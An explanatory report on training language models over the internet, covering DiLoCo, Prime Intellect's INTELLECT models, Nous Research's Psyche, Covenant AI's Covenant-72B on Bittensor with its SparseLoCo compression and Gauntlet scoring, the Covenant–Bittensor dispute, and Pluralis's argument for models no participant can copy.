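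A pseudo-gradient has as many entries as a gradient, but participants send it once every H steps instead of at every step. With H = 100, they send a hundredth as much data. Prime Intellect's first model, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion weights, so at 32 bits each its gradient is 320 gigabits. Over 100 steps, ordinary training would send 32,000 gigabits, while DiLoCo sends 320.

Lower-precision numbers reduce this further. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes sending each entry in 8 bits, which cut the 320 gigabits to 80 and raised the total saving to 400-fold. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software spread these across the range that contains nearly all the entries and cut off the few beyond it. The machines still added the entries in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up. Compared with sending gradients in 16 bits, as many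 developers already do, the saving is 200-fold.

Douillard and colleagues tested how rarely participants could synchronise before the model got worse. With eight participants synchronising every 500 steps (H = 500), a small model of 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). An ordinary run with the same amount of computing, synchronising at every step, reached 15.30. A run that did the same computing one step after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

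With DiLoCo alone, home connections are still too slow to train a very large model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over them in the ordinary way, and a 400-fold saving would leave about 13 years. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a model of the same size. To spend half its time computing, each participant would need a link of about 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training, 4.3 with H = 100 and 1.7 with H = 300. A company's data centre may have a 1.7-gigabit-per-second connection, but that is about 28 times a typical home upload speed. Reducing communication further requires stronger compression, which Covenant AI used for its 72-billion-weight model.

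### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens of text from October to November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers, each with eight H100 chips. Up to 14 servers worked at once, so the run used at most 112 chips at a time, in up to eight data centres across three continents. The links between servers carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second.

Each round took about 38 minutes of training on H = 100 steps, and then the nodes synchronised. How long that took depended on how far apart they were:

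| Location of the nodes | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent training | Share of the chips' peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | about 36% |

Jaghouar and colleagues also put communication at 2–10% of training time, but their measurements support that only for the American nodes, and the worldwide figure was 17%. The last column shows how much of a chip's theoretical speed goes into useful arithmetic. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, Meta reached 38–43% training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. INTELLECT-1 came close, but with less than a hundredth as many chips.

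Without DiLoCo and the 8-bit numbers, the run would have taken more than five years over the same connections. Each step took about 23 seconds, and synchronising in 32 bits after every step would have added about 31 minutes. Step 74,700 came roughly 80% of the way through, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps.

The run took 42 days. At 38 minutes of training and 7.8 of synchronising for every 100 steps, it should have taken about 30, so the 83% overstates the efficiency of the whole run. Interruptions probably explain much of the difference. Whenever a node joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. When four of the twelve nodes dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy. The software handled smaller losses automatically. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the others carried on without it if the signal stopped for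 six.

The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the Swiss universities used for the larger Apertus model. At $2 per chip-hour, even 112 chips running for all 42 days would have cost only about $226,000.

INTELLECT-1 was a reasonable but unimpressive model for that budget. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, between Meta's first Llama models with 7 billion weights (35.1%) and 13 billion (46.9%), which had also trained on 1 trillion tokens. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. INTELLECT-1 scores around 98 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, similar to a small Qwen coding model that Alibaba trained at about the same time with about the same amount of computing. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DiLoCo, because the models also learned from different data.

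### What more participants cost

Each extra participant makes DiLoCo a little less efficient, because the pseudo-gradients come from copies that have drifted apart. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four or eight copies at a time, holding the total amount of text constant and synchronising every 30 steps. They fitted a formula for the loss L, the measure of how wrong the predictions are, with N weights and M copies:

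L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

The extra computing needed to make up for eight copies follows from it:

1. Since 8^0.0116 is about 1.024, eight copies end up with a loss 2.4% higher than one copy does.
2. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so a model needs about 28% more weights to remove that 2.4%.
3. Charles and colleagues used 20 training tokens for every weight, so a model with 28% more weights also trains on 28% more text. The computing rises by 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.6 times.

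Epoch AI draws a slightly lower figure from the same paper, estimating that training across eight nodes takes 1.5 times the compute. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute by another 1.5, then 64 nodes need 2.25 times as much and 512 nodes need 3.4 times. Ten thousand nodes would need about 6 times as much (10,000 is 8^4.43, and 1.5^4.43 is about 6), so 10,000 participants would do the work of fewer than 1,700 training without this loss.

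Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fitted formula predicts that training on 10,000 nodes would take nearly nine times the computing, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies had a loss only 1.1% higher than ordinary training, which corresponds to about 1.25 times the computing, or 2.7 times when extrapolated to 10,000 nodes. At 10 billion weights, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training and four copies did 0.3% worse. A frontier model has far more weights, so its penalty might be very small. However, these experiments used at most eight copies.

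Douillard and colleagues tested up to 64 copies, but each added copy came with its own data and computing. Going from 8 copies to 64 multiplied the computing by eight and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. That is discouraging, although their small model had already trained on so much text that extra computing could do little for it.

The results also depend on careful tuning. Charles and colleagues tried many learning rates and batch sizes at each scale up to 2.4 billion weights. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues trained a model across three supercomputers, and its shortfall against centralised training was about ten times what Charles and colleagues found with four copies of a similar-sized model. A developer with one chance at an expensive run might get a result closer to that of the supercomputer run.

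### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, such as solutions to a mathematics problem, and each machine can do this alone. The machine needs the current weights but sends back only text and scores. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up perhaps 40 kilobytes, while one of INTELLECT-1's pseudo-gradients took up 10 gigabytes even at 8-bit precision.

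The machines don't have to wait much for each other either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep writing answers with a version of the model often two to five updates old while the new weights are being sent. Answers are also easier to check than pseudo-gradients, because a program can test whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a paper on Prime Intellect's next model, describes the first large run of this sort. Prime Intellect continued the reinforcement learning of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had published. Unlike in INTELLECT-1, anyone could contribute a machine without approval. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated answers. A separate group of machines used these answers to update the weights.

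Prime Intellect also changed the method so that the volunteers' machines could do a larger share of the work. The training software scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. If they all score the same, they don't show which way to move the weights, so the software discarded them and the volunteers' machines generated more. These machines ended up using four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

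Because anyone could take part, Prime Intellect needed to check that contributors had run the right model, not a smaller one. It developed TOPLOC, which attaches to each answer a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that a checker can recompute.

In reinforcement learning over the internet, each machine that writes answers needs enough memory for the whole model and has to download it again after updates. At 16 bits per weight, QwQ-32B is 64 gigabytes, which takes over eight minutes to download at one gigabit per second and more than two hours at 60 megabits per second. Somebody also has to pre-train the model first. Although the INTELLECT-2 run is good evidence that the system worked, it is weak evidence that the system produces better models, because INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

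Prime Intellect was much more ambitious when it launched the run. It argued in its announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, that reasoning models gave decentralised training its first chance of matching the best models anywhere.

### Nous Research and Psyche

Nous Research, known for its Hermes series of fine-tuned models, built a network called Psyche. *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes the company's plan to pre-train, fine-tune and serve its models there, using hardware left idle in data centres as owners install newer chips. A program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, coordinates the participants, while training data and gradients travel directly between their machines.

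Unlike DiLoCo's participants, Psyche's communicate after every step. To reduce traffic, each sends only the largest changes and saves up the smaller ones until they are large enough to send. An early version of this method trained a model with 15 billion weights in 2024.

Nous then pre-trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on Psyche. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes this as the largest pre-training run over the internet at that time. The model was still weak. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version saved after training on 1.2 trillion tokens scored 24.2% on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on the same version of the test, with about a fifth of the computing.

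Lidin and colleagues work for Covenant AI, which runs a competing network, so they had a reason to pick a comparison that favours their own model. They also describe the Consilience run as ongoing, and a model usually improves when its developers lower the learning rate at the end of training. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. K2, a model with 65 billion weights trained centrally on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% after training on 1.1 trillion tokens with more aggressive compression than INTELLECT-1, so training over the internet does not inevitably produce such a low score. The choice of data or some other part of Nous's training method is a more likely cause.

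Nous seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It then made what it called a move "from provability to performance" and began testing different mixtures of training text on small models to find a better one. The Psyche models on Hugging Face include a series from these tests, each with 4 billion weights and a different combination of sources.

Hermes 4.3 is a stronger model, but Nous did not pre-train it. Nous used Psyche to fine-tune Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion weights that ByteDance had published. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 nodes processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. The nodes exchanged data while computing, so communication caused no delay.

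Nous trained the model twice, first on a centralised system and then on Psyche, and found that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is the most direct comparison either company has made, and the result is encouraging. But the two versions used different training algorithms and each was trained only once, so the difference could be due to the network, the algorithm or chance. Fine-tuning is also a much smaller job than pre-training. At 144,000 tokens per second, the network would need about 80 days to process the trillion tokens that INTELLECT-1 trained on.

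### What the two companies did next

| Model | Weights | Type of training | Starting point | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Pre-training | None | Up to 14 approved nodes |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | More than 800 nodes, open to anyone |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Pre-training | None | Approved nodes |
| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | Fine-tuning | ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B | 24 nodes |
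| INTELLECT-3 | More than 100 billion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | Centralised |

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. It was larger than the company's earlier models and again used asynchronous reinforcement learning, but this time Prime Intellect trained it centrally. The most recent collaborative project in the company's posts up to June 2026 was SYNTHETIC-2, from July 2025, in which contributors generated four million reasoning examples. Later posts are about products such as Lab, a service for customers to train their own models.

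Those products have made Prime Intellect a successful business. The company's 2026 funding announcement, *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, published by Intel Capital, one of its investors, gives annualised revenue of more than $100 million and over 6,000 customers. Sacra, a research firm, values the company at $1 billion in its profile *Prime Intellect* and lists the company's sources of income as renting out GPUs, managing training for customers, inference, and sandboxes (isolated computers in which AI agents can work). *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) reports more than 300,000 downloads of the company's coding agent. In the funding announcement, the company promised "ever-larger compute clusters" and did not mention training over the internet.

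A run spread around the world spends 83% of its time training, so it needs about 1.2 times as many chip-hours as one in a single place. If using eight nodes also takes 1.5 times the computing, the total comes to about 1.8 times. The scattered chips would then have to be about 45% cheaper than chips in one data centre to break even, and the organiser would still have to pay for extra engineering. Donated chips are easily cheap enough, but a company that has to rent every chip may well find one cluster cheaper.

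This explains less about INTELLECT-3, because distance hampers reinforcement learning much less. Prime Intellect had already shown with INTELLECT-2 that strangers' machines could do most of the work. Epoch AI regards INTELLECT-3 as a step towards larger decentralised runs, since asynchronous training that works in one place could later be spread across many. Prime Intellect may still do that, but it has had nearly a year and seems to be putting its effort elsewhere.

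Prime Intellect's business gives it better reasons to stay centralised. According to the funding announcement, Ramp, a financial technology company, used Lab to train a model that finds answers in spreadsheets. A customer like that pays for speed, reliability and control over its data, and probably would not want that data on strangers' computers. INTELLECT-1 could not bring in money in the same way. Prime Intellect published the weights, data and software, so the contributors had nothing exclusive to own or charge for, despite the plan to share ownership. The company's GPU rental business also comes from that plan, which began with a marketplace for computing power from many suppliers, and it makes money without a shared model.

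The change therefore looks mainly like a business choice, although the extra cost of scattered chips probably made that choice easier. No one has tested the method's limits with a run at frontier scale. Nous kept using its network for Hermes 4.3, which suggests that training over the internet is practical at least for fine-tuning.

Both companies also moved from pre-training their own models to improving ones that Chinese companies had published. This was sensible, because Seed-OSS-36B gave Nous a far better starting point than Consilience could. But it means their best models depend on Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai continuing to pay for pre-training and give away the results.

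## Covenant-72B: training with anonymous participants paid in tokens

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its pre-training run anonymously and paid participants in cryptocurrency, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could join theirs. In March 2026, Covenant AI announced the resulting model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues describe its training as the largest collaborative pre-training run over the internet to date.

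The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI work in its own currency, TAO. TAO is also called a token, but it is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task, owner and rules, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3. Its researchers developed a method called SparseLoCo for training over ordinary internet connections, and a scoring system called Gauntlet to catch strangers who sent useless or copied work.

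### How SparseLoCo shrinks the updates

SparseLoCo works much like DiLoCo, except that each participant sends only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient and saves the rest for later. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe a round like this:

1. As in DiLoCo, a participant trains alone for many steps and ends with a pseudo-gradient, Δ.
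2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, e, slightly reduced: b = βe + Δ. Covenant AI used β = 0.95.
3. It keeps the k largest entries of b, ignoring their signs, and rounds them: s = Q(Top-k(b)). It sends s.
4. It stores whatever it did not send: new e = b − s.
5. Everyone averages the updates and moves the shared weights: new θ = θ − α × average(s). Covenant AI set α to 1 and lowered it to 0.65 late in the run, when the loss stopped improving.

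Suppose a participant may send only the largest of four entries, and its first pseudo-gradient is (0.10, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01). It sends 0.10 and stores the other three. In the next round the pseudo-gradient is (0.02, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01). Adding 95% of the stored values gives (0.02, 0.0585, −0.039, 0.0195), so it sends the second entry. A small change that repeats in the same direction is therefore sent eventually.

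For Covenant-72B, the software divided the model into blocks of 4,096 weights and sent 64 entries from each. The compression follows from that:

- Each entry takes 2 bits for its value, which allows four possible values, and 12 bits for its position, because 2¹² = 4,096.
- A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits.
- Sending the whole block at 32 bits per entry would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much.

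Participants synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each message, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent a full 32-bit gradient at every step. INTELLECT-1 reduced communication 400-fold. Most of each message consists of positions. In theory, using about 7.4 bits per position would raise the compression of each message to about 219 times, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding positions so tightly took too long.

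When Sarfi and colleagues added this selection to DiLoCo without other changes, the model's quality fell sharply. They suspect that DiLoCo's momentum kept pushing the model in the directions of the few large entries. SparseLoCo drops this shared momentum, and the stored leftovers have a similar effect because they also build up over many rounds.

In the main test, with a model of 512 million weights, eight participants and 15 steps between synchronisations, sending the 128 largest entries per block gave a loss of 2.70. Ordinary training reached 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. Sending randomly chosen entries gave 2.98, so picking the largest matters a lot.

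Covenant AI sent only half as many entries, though, and synchronised half as often. Sarfi and colleagues did not test that exact combination, only settings on either side of it, with 16 participants and 64 entries per block. With 15 steps between synchronisations, SparseLoCo performed about as well as DiLoCo (2.76 against 2.77). With 50 steps it was worse (2.92 against 2.87), and both were well behind ordinary training at 2.69. At Covenant AI's settings, SparseLoCo probably lost a little quality in exchange for a very large cut in traffic. These test models were more than 100 times smaller than Covenant-72B, and the quality penalty of DiLoCo-style training seems to shrink as models grow.

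SparseLoCo's download advantage over DiLoCo also shrinks as more people join, because each participant downloads everyone else's update separately, which takes about 38 gigabytes a round with 20 contributors. DiLoCo machines can add updates together as they pass them along, so for a model this size each would receive about 145 gigabytes a round at 8-bit precision, however many took part. SparseLoCo's downloads would reach that size with about 75 contributors, unless the software merged the updates on the way.

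### How Gauntlet scores strangers

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet and tested it on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Participants upload their updates, and a validator, a computer that judges them, measures how much each one helps. It takes a random sample of text and calculates

score = L(θ) − L(θ − cΔ),

where L is the loss on that text and c is a small number that sets how far to apply the update Δ. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. If the update makes the model worse, the score is negative.

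The validator has to run the model to get each score, so it tests only a few participants per round (five in the early run). Scores also vary a lot between rounds. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants it has just tested and updates a running rating for each, as chess federations do for players. It also quickly checks many more participants' updates to see whether they arrived on time, have the right format and come from a model that still matches the validator's.

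Copying is harder to catch. Participants can read each other's updates, so one could post somebody else's work, or register twice and send the same update under both names. To prevent this, Gauntlet gives each participant a different portion of text in every round. An update should lower the loss more on the text its sender trained on than on other text, and a copied update has no such advantage on the copier's portion. The validator records +1 or −1 for each comparison and keeps a running average, μ, which is positive for honest participants and stays near zero for copiers. The final score is μ times the rating, so copying earns almost nothing.

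This test shows that a participant did some training on their own text, but not how much. Someone who mixed a copied update with a little training of their own could probably pass.

Each participant's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. If three participants score 10, 8 and 4, the differences are 6, 4 and 0 and their squares are 36, 16 and 0, so the first gets 69% of the payout, the second 31% and the third nothing. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would combine them into one strong entry instead of registering ten weak ones.

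Gauntlet doesn't check that participants followed the instructions exactly. They can train on more text than the standard script asks for or tune their own settings, and they earn more if this works. In the early test, the network and a centrally trained model both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, and their scores on two other benchmarks were within half a point of each other. But the network may have needed more text to get the same result. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues could only estimate that participants had processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run.

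Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that a bad update can do damage before its sender's score drops, and that the score may miss some malicious behaviour. For Covenant-72B they scaled every update relative to the median size so that one huge update couldn't dominate the average. Scaling wouldn't stop a normal-sized update that improves predictions on ordinary text while also teaching the model something harmful.

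### What the run produced

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues asked each participant to use at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained for a fixed 20 minutes per round, and the validator then chose up to 20 updates to include. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The run lasted about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about 91 days. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and a thirteenth as much as the larger Apertus model.

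The table compares the finished model with INTELLECT-1 and two centrally trained models, LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and K2 from 2024. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
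| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as good models from two or three years earlier, after training on less text. That is a real achievement for a group of strangers, and far ahead of any earlier run over the internet. But its lead on MMLU came from the last 1.3% of the training text, when Covenant AI switched from ordinary web pages to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before the switch it scored 62.5, behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, and afterwards it scored 67.1. Lidin and colleagues attribute its lower HellaSwag score to differences in data and recipe rather than to the network, and by the same reasoning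 the network can't be credited with its MMLU lead.

The model was also well behind its contemporaries. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about 14 times as much text as Covenant-72B. During pre-training, Covenant-72B could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages. Covenant AI then fine-tuned a chat version outside the network and raised this limit to 8,192 tokens. The chat version scored higher than K2's on a test of competition mathematics (26.3% against 19.1%) but much lower on school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

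### Checking the communication time

Lidin and colleagues report that synchronising took 70 seconds per round, which left 94.5% of the time for training (20 minutes out of 21 minutes and 10 seconds). They say that this assumes each "node" received at most 500 megabits per second and sent at most 110. Those speeds don't fit the size of the updates:

1. The model has 72.7 billion weights, or 17.8 million blocks of 4,096.
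2. At 896 bits per block, one update is 15.9 gigabits, about 2 gigabytes.
3. With 20 contributors, each has to fetch 19 updates, or about 302 gigabits.
4. At 500 megabits per second, that takes about 605 seconds, or ten minutes. Sending its own update at 110 megabits per second would take another 145 seconds.

Tighter encoding of the positions can't explain the difference, because even the theoretical minimum would leave a download of nearly seven minutes.

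The numbers would fit if the limits applied to each GPU. A server with eight GPUs could then receive 4 gigabits per second, which would cut the download to about 76 seconds, or 63 seconds with the average number of contributors. The paper never defines "node". Sarfi and colleagues report the same 70 seconds as a measurement on a "test node", which doesn't settle whether the limits were per GPU. They also report 12 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights. With 15 participants and the same compression, that download would take about 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second, so the 12-second figure also implies a faster connection. The per-GPU limit is an inference from this arithmetic, and the two papers may have measured something else.

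If each server really had been limited to 500 megabits per second, participants would have spent roughly two-thirds of their time training. The reported 94.5% is plausible at 4 gigabits per second, but that speed matches the best connections in INTELLECT-1 and is far faster than most home connections.

The 94.5% is also only the share of time set aside for training, and the chips may not have been busy throughout. Under the standard settings, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute window, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sarfi and colleagues assume that a server with eight B200 chips runs at 40% of its theoretical peak, and at that speed the work would take about six minutes. Their figure for the peak is generous, but even at half the speed the work would take only twelve minutes. A fixed window has to be long enough for the slowest participant, so the faster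 ones may have waited.

Nearly a third of the updates also never entered the model, because more participants sent updates than the validator accepted. Covenant AI planned this surplus so that it could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. The waste seems reasonable for a system that lets strangers come and go, but a developer with its own data centre doesn't have it.

### How open the run was

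Anyone could take part without permission, but few people could afford to. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, eight B200s cost about $17,500 a month to rent. This expense is hard to avoid because data parallelism requires every participant to hold the whole model. For each weight, training also stores SparseLoCo's leftover and two values used by the training algorithm. At 32 bits per number, the total, including the weights, is about 1.2 terabytes.

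Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the run. They call this a minimum because they counted blockchain registrations, which can pass from one person to another. But one person can also hold several registrations, so the number of people could also be lower than 70. Halfway through the run, Covenant AI had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps because too few people were taking part for its original schedule.

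Several parts of the run were not decentralised at all:

- Covenant AI chose the model's design, the training text and the schedule, and changed the settings as the run went on.
- A validator decided whose updates counted. Bittensor lets several validators score participants and combines their scores. But in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most TAO at stake, meaning put up as a deposit, also published the list of contributors and the saved copies of the model for newcomers.
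- Every update passed through storage that participants rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company. The Gauntlet paper accepts that this makes the system only as reliable as the provider.
- The blockchain itself is not open to all comers either. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, it runs on "proof of authority", in which approved operators maintain the ledger, under the control of the Opentensor Foundation.

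The run decentralised the supply of computing, which is an advance, but a few organisations kept control, and any one of them could have interrupted the training.

### Who paid for it

Bittensor pays participants by creating new TAO. It issued 7,200 a day until December 2025 and has issued 3,600 a day since, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, a German report on decentralised training. At the April 2026 price of about $294, the daily issue was worth about $1.1 million.

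That was plenty for a run of this size. An average of 24.4 participants with eight chips each, at $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $14,000 a day, or $1.3 million for the whole run. The daily cost is a little over 1% of the value of the TAO issued each day at the April price. The run would need a larger share than that, because validators and subnet owners also receive some of the new TAO, but the share would still be small. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* cites Barry Silbert's figure of more than $100 million a year for participants across Bittensor's 128 subnets. Silbert founded Digital Currency Group, whose subsidiary Yuma invests in the network.

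To pay for electricity, participants have to sell their new TAO, mostly to investors who hope the price will rise. Each new unit also slightly dilutes existing holdings. So the investors paid for Covenant-72B in the hope that Bittensor would become valuable, without getting any claim on the model's income. There was no income, because Covenant AI published the weights under the Apache licence. It could hardly have kept them secret anyway, since every participant already had a full copy. In Long's plan, users' fees would pay the participants instead.

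How much each subnet receives also depends on investors. Each subnet has its own coin, which people buy with TAO. Since the TaoFlow upgrade, a subnet receives new TAO only if more money flows into it than out, BTC-ECHO reports. A subnet may attract buyers by training a good model, but also by promising a lot. Mark Basa, who runs a website that tracks the subnets, told MPost that some had received millions and built very little.

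*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that stake was a strong predictor of what people earned and performance scores were a weak one. This suggests that Bittensor as a whole rewards capital more reliably than work, but it doesn't show that Gauntlet paid participants badly.

A participant who rents chips in dollars and earns TAO also bears exchange-rate risk. TAO fell 10.9% on a single day in November 2026. Brooks (2026), in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, attributes the fall to a general retreat from cryptocurrencies. A drop like that can wipe out a participant's profit even if their work was excellent.

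### The break with Bittensor

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, credits Covenant-72B with driving a 90% rise in the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, in March 2026, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the model. On 9 April, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of controlling a network he claimed not to run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people officially had to approve upgrades together, but Dare said Steeves made the decisions. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off new TAO to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its right to moderate its own discussion channels, scrapping its subnet infrastructure and selling large amounts of TAO to pressure the company. Steeves had co-authored the Gauntlet paper less than a year earlier.

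Steeves did not answer the specific charges. He wrote that the episode would lead to the first subnets that "run headless", meaning without a company in charge. He also wrote that Bittensor would introduce "lock-based" ownership, in which subnet owners would commit their coins for a set time, so investors could see well in advance if an owner was preparing to leave. That would address sudden departures like Covenant AI's, but not the complaint that one man controlled the upgrades.

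On the day of Dare's statement, a new website called Tao Papers published documents that it attributed to whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from systems that Steeves controlled, and that the two other signatories had approved them within minutes. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant AI's charges.

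TAO fell 15% in two hours, and people on X also criticised Covenant AI for giving its community no warning. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* repeats one user's claim, also unverified, that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO, worth more than $10 million, as it left. If the claim is true, the company profited by selling before its own announcement brought the price down.

Dare's general complaint seems well founded, because a blockchain controlled by one foundation is not decentralised in the way Bittensor's supporters describe. His account of what Steeves did to Covenant AI may also be accurate, but so far it rests mainly on his word. Either way, the dispute showed how much a training network depends on whoever controls the pay. If Dare is right, one person was able to cut off a subnet's income without interfering with its GPUs. The finished model was unaffected because its weights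 were already public.

Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere and announce new projects soon. Its researchers were still revising the SparseLoCo paper in July 2026, but the company does not appear to have announced another training run. Bittensor has continued without Covenant AI. In September, Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, an article based on a company announcement, reported that Yuma had more than $200 million staked on the network. The current status of Subnet 3 is less clear.

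### 0G Labs' rival claim

Two weeks before the dispute became public, 0G Labs, a competitor that builds a blockchain for AI agents, challenged Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run of its kind. In a press release, it said it had trained a larger model, DiLoCoX-107B, eight months earlier (0G Labs, 2026). It says the model has 107 billion weights, 48% more than Covenant-72B, and was developed with the telephone company China Mobile over connections of 1 gigabit per second. It also reports communicating 357 times more efficiently than with the standard method. 0G Labs calls the research peer-reviewed, but the only place of publication it names is a preprint server, which doesn't carry out peer review.

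The release doesn't include information about who owned the machines, which matters more than the number of weights. If they all belonged to 0G Labs or China Mobile, the run was centralised training over slow connections, like the trial in which Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues linked three supercomputers. That would be useful engineering, and the run might be larger than Covenant AI's, but it would not show that independent owners can train a model together, let alone strangers who have to be paid and checked. Covenant AI published evidence that they can, including a count of participants from a public blockchain.

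Size alone is also a poor measure of success, as Consilience's low scores showed. In the same release, 0G Labs promised to retrain its model in public and publish the weights, saved versions and test results, which would allow a fair comparison of quality.

According to 0G Labs, DiLoCoX also splits the model across machines, so no participant would have to hold all the weights and each would need less memory than in Covenant AI's run.

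## Pluralis: a jointly trained model that no participant can copy

Covenant AI divided the training text among its participants, and each ended up with a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research divides the model itself, so each participant holds only a few of its layers. Long's main reason is economic.

### Long's argument

Long begins with the cost of a frontier model and ends with a rule about who may hold the weights:

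1. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than volunteers have ever given to a project.
2. The network therefore has to pay the people who supply the machines.
3. That money has to come from the people who use the finished model.
4. Users will pay the network only if nobody else can offer them the same model for less.
5. A company with an efficient data centre could serve the model more cheaply than a scattered network, so the network must keep every participant from obtaining all the weights.
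6. The model therefore runs only inside the network. The people who trained it own shares in proportion to the computing they contributed, and the income from users goes to them.

Long supports the first two steps by comparing volunteers with people who get paid. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked in March 2020, when volunteers used more than two million devices to help search for Covid-19 treatments. Together the devices reached 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations per second). The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could in theory do nearly 300 times as much. Bitcoin miners are paid, and in 2022 their machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times what Meta's H100s would draw. This is good evidence that pay attracts machines, but weaker evidence about training, because mining machines hardly need to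 communicate and most can't train a model.

Paying in shares also gives contributors, who have to pay for electricity, a reason to avoid models they expect to be useless. Those with cheaper power profit more from the same work. Long expects this to push networks towards useful models and low costs.

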